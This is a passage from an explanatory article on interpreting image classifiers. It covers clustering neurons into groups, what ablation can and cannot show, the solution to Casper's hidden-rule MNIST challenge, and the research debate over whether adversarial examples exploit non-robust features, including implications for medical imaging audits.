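Duplicate neurons could also explain some of the coherence. These methods all tend to group copies of the same neuron together, and such a group will be coherent even if it does nothing that a single neuron doesn't do. Hod and colleagues doubt that duplicates account for all their results, because groups based on activity, which should pick up duplicates more easily, weren't reliably better than groups based on weights. But the CIFAR-10 network is an exception, and it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off and so encourages a network to keep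 duplicates.

The paper's second argument is that networks trained without dropout, which should have fewer duplicates, often had more important and more coherent groups. However, the paper gives the same figures for these networks in the ablation tests and the visualisation tests. At least one set is probably a copying error, so this argument offers little support until the correct figures are available.

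### Groups and classes

The two measures of coherence that involve class labels gave mostly negative results. The class range was significantly wider than chance in two of the 20 combinations, and the network's preference for one class was significantly stronger than chance in four of the 20. In every combination, the average class range was narrower than for random groups. In VGG-16, removing a real group reduced accuracy more than removing a random one, but the loss was spread more evenly over the classes.

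Filan calls this a negative result and says it is in some tension with the usual view that neurons learn features people can understand. On that view, some features should matter more for some classes than for others. One possible reply is that simple shapes are useful for many classes. A curve detector can help a network recognise wheels, cups and faces, so removing it might harm hundreds of ImageNet classes about equally.

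This reply works less well for MNIST. A group that detects loops should matter much more for 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s than for 1s and 7s, and a group that detects the stroke across the top should matter more for 5s and 7s. But in all eight MNIST combinations, the class range was no wider than expected by chance. So probably few, if any, of the clusters in these networks correspond to loops and bars. The networks could still represent such features in single neurons, or in groups that these methods split up or combine with others.

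### Groups that share image patches

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, form groups from the images that excite neurons, after first selecting the neurons that matter. They start with one neuron, such as the output for "bee", and find the 50 image patches that activate it most. They then look for a small set of neurons in the previous layer whose removal changes this list of patches as much as possible. If *V* is the original list and *V′* the list after removing a set *S*, the aim is to find the *S* that minimises

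*|V′ ∩ V|*

which is the number of patches that remain on the list. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimate each neuron's influence from gradients, which measure how a small change in one neuron affects another, and keep the most influential ones, usually 16. They call these *core concept neurons* and repeat the process for each of them, one layer further back.

To form groups, they first sort each neuron's top patches into clusters of similar patches. Two neurons belong to the same group if they share a kind of patch. A polysemantic neuron has several kinds of patch, so it can belong to several groups. In the clusterings by Watanabe and by Hod and colleagues, each neuron belongs to only one group.

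Cao and colleagues also score how strongly a new image activates a group. They divide each neuron's activation by its highest value in the dataset, then take the geometric mean of the results. If three neurons are at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 of their maximum, the ordinary average is 0.60 but the geometric mean is 0.20. So a high score requires all the neurons in the group to respond, which reduces the influence of a neuron that is responding to something else.

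In tests on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the core neurons mattered far more than random ones. Removing the core neurons from one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to almost zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The network also kept much more of its accuracy when the researchers left only the core neurons than when they left only a random set.

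Comparing the neuron groups with random ones shows that the method finds influential neurons, but not that the groups are meaningful. The researchers selected the core neurons for their influence, so any way of dividing them up would produce groups with more influence than random neurons. Testing the grouping would require shuffling the core neurons among the groups and comparing the real groups with the shuffled ones.

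The bee example comes closer to testing what a group represents. In a late layer of ResNet-50, Cao and colleagues found three groups for the class "bee", whose patches showed pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Many images that the network had wrongly labelled "bee" scored highly for petals and green backgrounds. Removing either of these groups changed the network's probabilities enough that it no longer chose "bee", while removing random neurons had almost no effect.

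They then searched for the images whose score for "bee" fell most when they removed each group. Removing the petal group most affected images with petals, and the other two groups also matched their labels. This is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy, because it connects the effect of a group to particular images. But these images also contain other things that usually accompany petals, such as pink colour and blurred backgrounds, so the group may respond to those instead. Testing pictures of the same flower in blue, or of a pink cloth in the same place, would help to show which.

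### Training a network to have separate groups

Clusters may be hard to interpret because ordinary networks don't divide cleanly. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured how separate the groups in a layer are by the share of squared weights that lie inside them:

*C = Σ w² inside groups / Σ w² overall*

With *k* equal groups chosen at random, *C* is about 1/*k*. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering into two groups gave a *C* of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. The groups that clustering finds in such a network still depend heavily on each other.

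The researchers therefore trained networks with a reward for a high *C*, after dividing the neurons into four arbitrary blocks. They tested whether each block was sufficient to recognise a class by switching off all the other blocks, and whether it was necessary by switching off only that block. In the CIFAR-10 network, one block was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks.

Blocks in an ordinary network, trained without the reward for separate groups, also specialised in particular classes. Golechha and colleagues conclude that training with the reward did not increase specialisation. A difference between classes is therefore weak evidence that a group is a natural unit of the network.

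The training did make the computation for each class more compact. When the researchers repeatedly deleted connections that a class did not need, the ordinary network kept 61.25% more parameters per class on average than the network trained with the reward. The reward's removal of connections between blocks can't account for the difference alone, since these made up less than 0.4% of the network's parameters. A smaller set of connections is easier to study, but the neurons in it may not detect anything a person could name.

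### What removing a group can establish

Ablation can show that a network depends on a group of neurons, which a correlation map or a set of top images can't, but it doesn't show what the group represents. In the network that Golechha and colleagues trained, the block that was most important for recognising ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds. They point out that all three have a pointed front. Photographs of all three also tend to contain a lot of blue, from the sky or the sea. The ablation results fit an explanation based on shape and one based on colour equally well.

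A group can even matter to the network without carrying any information about the picture. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for every picture, and the next layer relies on that constant. Setting the neuron to zero shifts every sum it feeds into and may sharply lower the network's accuracy. Replacing its activation with its average would change nothing, because the average is also 5. The importance scores of Hod and colleagues come from setting weights to zero, so they may include effects of this kind. The neurons that cause the stray patches in vision transformers also matter without representing a property of the picture.

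As with single neurons, removing one group may not reduce accuracy if another group performs the same function. A researcher would have to remove both together to see the effect, and the number of pairs to test grows quickly with the number of groups.

Ablation is more informative when the test images differ in only one property. To test a group thought to represent closed loops, one could take closed digits, open a small gap in each, and measure how much the gap changes the network's output. If the group represents closure, removing it should make the network respond much less to the gap, but about the same to other changes, such as a thicker or slanted stroke. The random groups should match the real one in size, layer, and how much accuracy the network loses without them. Otherwise, a group could pass because removing it damages the network so badly that the network stops responding to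 anything.

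## Evidence from networks whose rule is known

Nobody has a correct answer for what a group of neurons in an ordinary classifier represents. To have a known rule to check against, a researcher can invent one for labelling images, train a network on the labels, and ask other people to work out the rule. However, the network may not follow that rule, because it may produce the same labels by another method or match them on only most of the images.

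### A hidden rule for labelling digits

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, labelled every MNIST image 0 or 1 by a secret rule and trained a small convolutional network on the labelled images. The network labelled 95.58% of the test images correctly. Casper challenged others to recover the rule and gave them a few hints, including one image of a handwritten 1.

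The rule, as Casper revealed in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, depends on how far an image *x* is from the hint image *t*, adding up the differences in brightness over all the pixels:

*distance = Σ|xᵢ − tᵢ|*

Images at a small or large distance have the label 1, and images at a medium distance have the label 0.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge. They started with the last hidden layer, using principal component analysis to plot the activations of its 200 neurons for each image as a point in two dimensions. The points formed a V, with images that the network labelled 0 near the corner and images that it labelled 1 along the two arms.

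They then made a synthetic image to excite each neuron. Many of these images showed either a 1 or the negative of a 1, and the corresponding neurons accounted for most of the two arms. The hint image lay at the far end of one arm. The digit furthest along the other arm was a 0, which did not help them, but the negative of the hint image matched that arm's direction perfectly.

After some trial and error, they arrived at a score:

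*s = Σxᵢ(tᵢ − ½)*

Here *x* ranges from 0 to 255 and *t* from 0 to 1. A rule that predicts the label 0 when *s* is between −17,305 and −7,762, and 1 otherwise, matched the network's output on 96.2% of images.

This is almost the same as Casper's rule. Put both images on a scale from 0 to 1. Where *tᵢ* is 1, the difference |*xᵢ* − *tᵢ*| is 1 − *xᵢ*, and where *tᵢ* is 0, it is *xᵢ*. Adding these up gives

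*distance = Σtᵢ − 2s*

so a medium distance is the same thing as a medium score. The match is only approximate for the real hint image, because some of its pixels are grey.

### Testing the two groups by intervention

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect the hint image, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. They first tried setting a group's activations to zero. This test failed because the negative detectors lower the network's score for label 1 even when they detect nothing. Setting them to zero removed this constant contribution, and the network gave almost every image the label 1.

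They therefore replaced each activation with its lowest value in the dataset. Replacing the activations of the negative detectors reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images closer to the negative, but barely changed it on images closer to the hint image. Replacing those of the other group had the opposite effect. This result is what we would expect if the two groups do different jobs, whereas a general loss of accuracy would have been consistent with many other explanations.

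Their last test was *causal scrubbing*, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different image. The researcher picks an image for which the swap should not matter if the explanation is right. For the 121 idle neurons, they could use any image. For a detector that should be silent, they used any other image on which it should be silent, and for one that should be active, they used an image with a similar score *s*. When they made all the swaps at once, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

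The swapped images had to match in score but could show different digits. If the detectors had depended on a particular stroke, the swaps should have disrupted them, at least where different digits have similar scores. The test is less informative about images close to the hint image, because many of those are 1s.

The interventions also distinguish this solution from a lucky guess. Casper reports that one person found the rule from the hint by playing with the network, without looking inside it. That person knew how the labels worked but had no evidence about any neuron.

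A second challenge had the opposite result. Casper trained a small transformer to label pairs of numbers by a more complicated formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network computed its answers, but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the formula from it. Casper accepted this and concluded that the network had learned to interpolate between nearby training examples. So a network can match most of a rule's labels without containing anything that corresponds to the rule.

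### A pixel template that looks like a stroke

Someone who saw only the synthetic images could reasonably have called the first group "detectors of 1s" or "detectors of upright strokes". A smaller version of the rule shows why both names would be wrong. Let the target be a 3 × 3 image with the middle column lit:

| Picture | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| The upright bar itself | 0 |
| A blank image | 3 |
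| A horizontal bar in the middle row | 4 |
| The upright bar, moved one column to the left | 6 |
| The smallest ring | 7 |
| The negative of the upright bar | 9 |

Suppose an image has the label 1 if its distance is at most 3 or at least 7. The blank image then has the same label as the bar, although it contains no stroke, and moving the bar by one column changes its label. The ring has the label 1 only because it has so much ink in the wrong places.

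The same is true of the full-sized rule. The score *s* is half the ink on the target minus half the ink off it. A blank image scores 0, which is above −7,762, so the formula gives it the label 1. The network might respond differently, since no training image was blank. The formula also explains why the digit furthest along the second arm was a 0, because a large, thick 0 has a lot of ink away from the target.

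### The rule in the weights of a bilinear layer

Pearce and colleagues later repeated the task with a bilinear layer, whose weights they could break down into eigenvectors. They described the rule as high similarity to the target or to its negative, and analysed the difference between the network's two outputs. One eigenvector had a large positive eigenvalue and was enough to do the task. Plotted as an image, it showed the target, with positive regions that respond to the target and negative regions that respond to its negative.

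It makes sense that a single eigenvector is enough. The two thresholds that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found are equally far from their midpoint, about −12,534, so the rule for label 1 is

*(s + 12,534)² > 4,772²*

This is the square of one weighted sum plus a constant, and a bilinear layer with biases can compute it exactly. Without biases, the square would have to be centred on *s* = 0. Pearce and colleagues found that this network, unlike their others, benefited greatly from biases.

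Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to reflect slight overfitting, and both disappeared when the researchers regularised the network more strongly. One of them penalised diagonal strokes. A person can name that feature, and the network used it a little, but it was not part of the rule.

The decomposition has an advantage over the first solution because it needs neither the dataset nor a hint. But it does not work on Casper's original network, and Pearce and colleagues knew the answer before they looked at the picture it produced. A blind test on a new rule would show how often people recognise the right answer in such a picture.

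### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In the challenge, a person could at least state the right description. Adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool a classifier, suggest that this is not always possible. The standard way to make one is to change all the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most raises the score for a chosen wrong label, while keeping the total change below a limit *ε*.

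Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these changes work because they alter patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If *y* is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, then

*usefulness = average of y·f(x)*
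*robust usefulness = average of the lowest y·f(x + δ)*

where *δ* is any change within the limit. A feature is *non-robust* if it is useful but its robust usefulness is negative. This definition is broader than the one used so far, because it does not require any network to use the feature.

A scattered pattern can easily be non-robust. Suppose two classes of 784-pixel images both look like noise, and each pixel has a standard deviation of 1. In the first class, half the pixels, chosen at random, are brighter by 0.1 on average and the rest are darker by 0.1. In the second class, these differences are reversed. Classifying by one pixel is right 54% of the time. If a neuron has weights of 1 on the first set of pixels and −1 on the rest, its weighted sum averages 78.4 for the first class and −78.4 for the second, with a standard deviation of 28, so classifying by the sign of the sum is right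 99.7% of the time.

Changing every pixel by 0.2 in the unfavourable direction, a fifth of the pixel's normal variation, moves the average sum from 78.4 to −78.4 and makes the neuron wrong 99.7% of the time. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a formula for weighted sums in which robust usefulness falls linearly as *ε* grows. In this example it is 0.94 − 9.4*ε*, which reaches zero at *ε* = 0.1. The neuron would classify ordinary images very accurately even though its weight image would look like static.

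To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. They first trained a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, which is called adversarial training and discourages reliance on non-robust features. For each training image, they then took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced the same activations in the last hidden layer of this network. The adjusted image received the first image's label. In principle, only the robust features now matched the label. Doing the same with an ordinary network gave a non-robust set, whose images mostly still looked like the unrelated ones. They trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on real photographs:

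| Training | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy under attack (*ε* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Ordinary training on the robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Ordinary training on the non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% |

In a second experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, and then used that label for training. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new network trained on them still classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 87.9%.

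The strictest version replaced each label with the next one on the list, so every picture of a dog, for example, was labelled "frog" and altered towards "frog". The visible content of the pictures then predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that learned from it would call real dogs frogs. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of real test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%, so it had mainly learned from the invisible changes. It was also right 44% of the time on a separately collected test set, so the patterns were not peculiar to the original collection of pictures.

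### Bugs, features or both

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, one of several replies published in 2019, Wallace questioned whether the invisible changes were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and trained a new network on those images, using the first network's wrong answers as labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set, although Wallace had not altered the images. Wallace also used an MNIST digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. On this view, the labels carry information about the first network, so the second network partly copies it.

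*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides a control. Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples, the new network gave the correct label for only 2.5% of real images and the shifted label for 75.9%. In both versions of the experiment, the labels were paired with changes that fooled a trained network, but the new network learned something true about photographs only from the standard changes. So the leak that Wallace describes can't be the whole explanation, and some adversarial examples exploit faults of one particular network.

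Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted Nakkiran's result. They agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs, and said they had meant only that fixing the bugs would not remove the useful non-robust features. They also treated Wallace's copying as a way of passing on features, since a network may learn from wrong labels that green backgrounds go with frogs. A green background is visible, so learning from mislabelled images does not by itself prove that the patterns are invisible.

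Goh found a flaw in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Combining a robust, useful feature with a sensitive but useless one produces a feature that meets the definition, even though only its robust part is predictive. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the experiment with shifted labels largely answers this objection. If the non-robust features were only such combinations, altering the useless part would have left the predictive part attached to the wrong label, and the new network would have failed on real images.

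In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether other training methods could learn from the non-robust set. They used three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches, and trained a simple classifier on the activations each produced. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method, including training with labels, was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. They call non-robust features shortcuts that depend on the training method. This gives good reason to doubt that such features describe the object in the picture, but an ordinary classifier can still rely on them.

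Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated the main experiments, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for shifted ones. To separate bugs from features, they checked whether an adversarial example also changed the outputs of four other networks trained from different random starts. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, 64.3% of successful attacks barely affected the other networks. At 8/255, that share fell to 0.2%. The smallest attacks therefore seem to exploit mostly bugs, and the larger ones mostly features. The measure would count a real feature as a bug if only one of the networks had learned it.

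Crawford and colleagues also found that the training set its builders called "robust" still contains non-robust features. Under attacks of size 8/255, a network trained on it had 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the attacks also affected the other networks.

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the main cause may be that networks store features in overlapping directions. They found that adversarial training changes the amount of overlap in both toy networks and an image classifier. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training reduces overlap by removing non-robust features, which leaves the network with fewer features to store. In a test on artificial data whose non-robust features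 were known, the network dropped exactly those features. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a different cause, the very large number of dimensions in the set of images that a network accepts as one class.

Non-robust features can matter even when nobody attacks the network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and presents causal evidence that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks on those images.

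### What a person can name and what a network uses

In the experiment with shifted labels, the objects in the pictures were easy to name and predicted every training label, but the network mostly relied on something else. A property can therefore be easy to name and predict the labels perfectly without the network using it much. The experiment also shows that a network can use patterns that nobody can name. A person could name what Casper's network used, but only after giving up the more natural name, "a 1".

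Whether people can name a pattern also depends on how hard they have looked. The second arm of the V had no obvious meaning until Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried the negative of the hint image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features may be easier to interpret than they look, because they respond to small patterns entangled with robust, meaningful ones. It distinguishes these features from dataset artefacts unrelated to any robust feature, but a noise-like picture of a feature does not show which kind it is.

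Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This goes too far if it covers every neuron, since one neuron can have a meaningful function in a network that also uses meaningless patterns. The conclusion is more convincing for explanations of a network's whole output.

### Claims about shape and shortcuts

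A classifier that still recognises an object in a silhouette or line drawing can use shape, but shape may not decide its answer on ordinary photographs, which also contain other evidence. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained on either the robust or the non-robust set alone reached more than 85% accuracy.

A stronger test puts the two kinds of evidence in conflict, as an adversarial example does by changing the invisible patterns while the object keeps its shape. At *ε* = 0.5, the ordinary network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments had an accuracy of 0%, so the intact shape was not enough to keep its answers correct. But the attack might have exploited a bug, and the tester would need to check whether the altered images also fool other networks. Resistance to attack doesn't establish reliance on shape either, because a large green background survives small pixel changes as well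 as a frog's outline does.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained only on the invisible changes reached 59.24% accuracy on microscope images of tissue, against 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, against 50% for guessing.

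Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, on the original test images and on versions with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar damage:

| Images | Training | Original test images | Damaged test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
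| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

A hospital that tested only on images like those used in training would choose the ordinary network, which might do much worse after the hospital changed its scanner settings. This predicted drop is an inference, because Mouton and colleagues tested artificial damage on images of 32 × 32 pixels, not scans from another hospital. The differences may also have other causes, since adversarial training affects more than which features a network uses.

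One of their examples shows how easily a feature could get the wrong name. Two networks identified a right kidney in a CT scan, and the researchers mapped how sensitive each output was to each pixel. The adversarially trained network's map concentrated on anatomy relevant to the kidney. The ordinary network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly after a slight alteration to the scan. The ordinary network's correct answer therefore doesn't show that it recognised the kidney's anatomy, and "kidney" describes its output, not the evidence for it. This is a single scan, and a noisy sensitivity map can't show what that evidence was.

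The same problem affects audits that look for shortcuts. Suppose an auditor suspects that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray, but accuracy stays the same when the mark is covered. This counts against that shortcut, but not against a faint pattern that one hospital's scanner leaves across the whole image. A list of visible features would omit such a pattern, and covering one region would not remove it. The auditor would also need X-rays from hospitals that did not contribute to the training set, ideally with a different relation between scanner and disease.

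If accuracy falls when the auditor covers the mark, the network may be using the mark, or the cover may have hidden part of the lung or introduced an edge that disrupts the network's predictions. Swapping marks between X-rays of sick and healthy patients would be more convincing, because the pictures would otherwise stay normal. If the network is using the marks, its predictions should change with them.

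Even a well-tested explanation can miss a shortcut that the network uses. Causal scrubbing preserved at most 94% of the labels in Casper's network, which is a strong result for such a test. In a medical classifier, the other 6% could include every patient from one small clinic. An auditor should therefore check whether the images on which the explanation fails share a hospital, a scanner or a type of patient.
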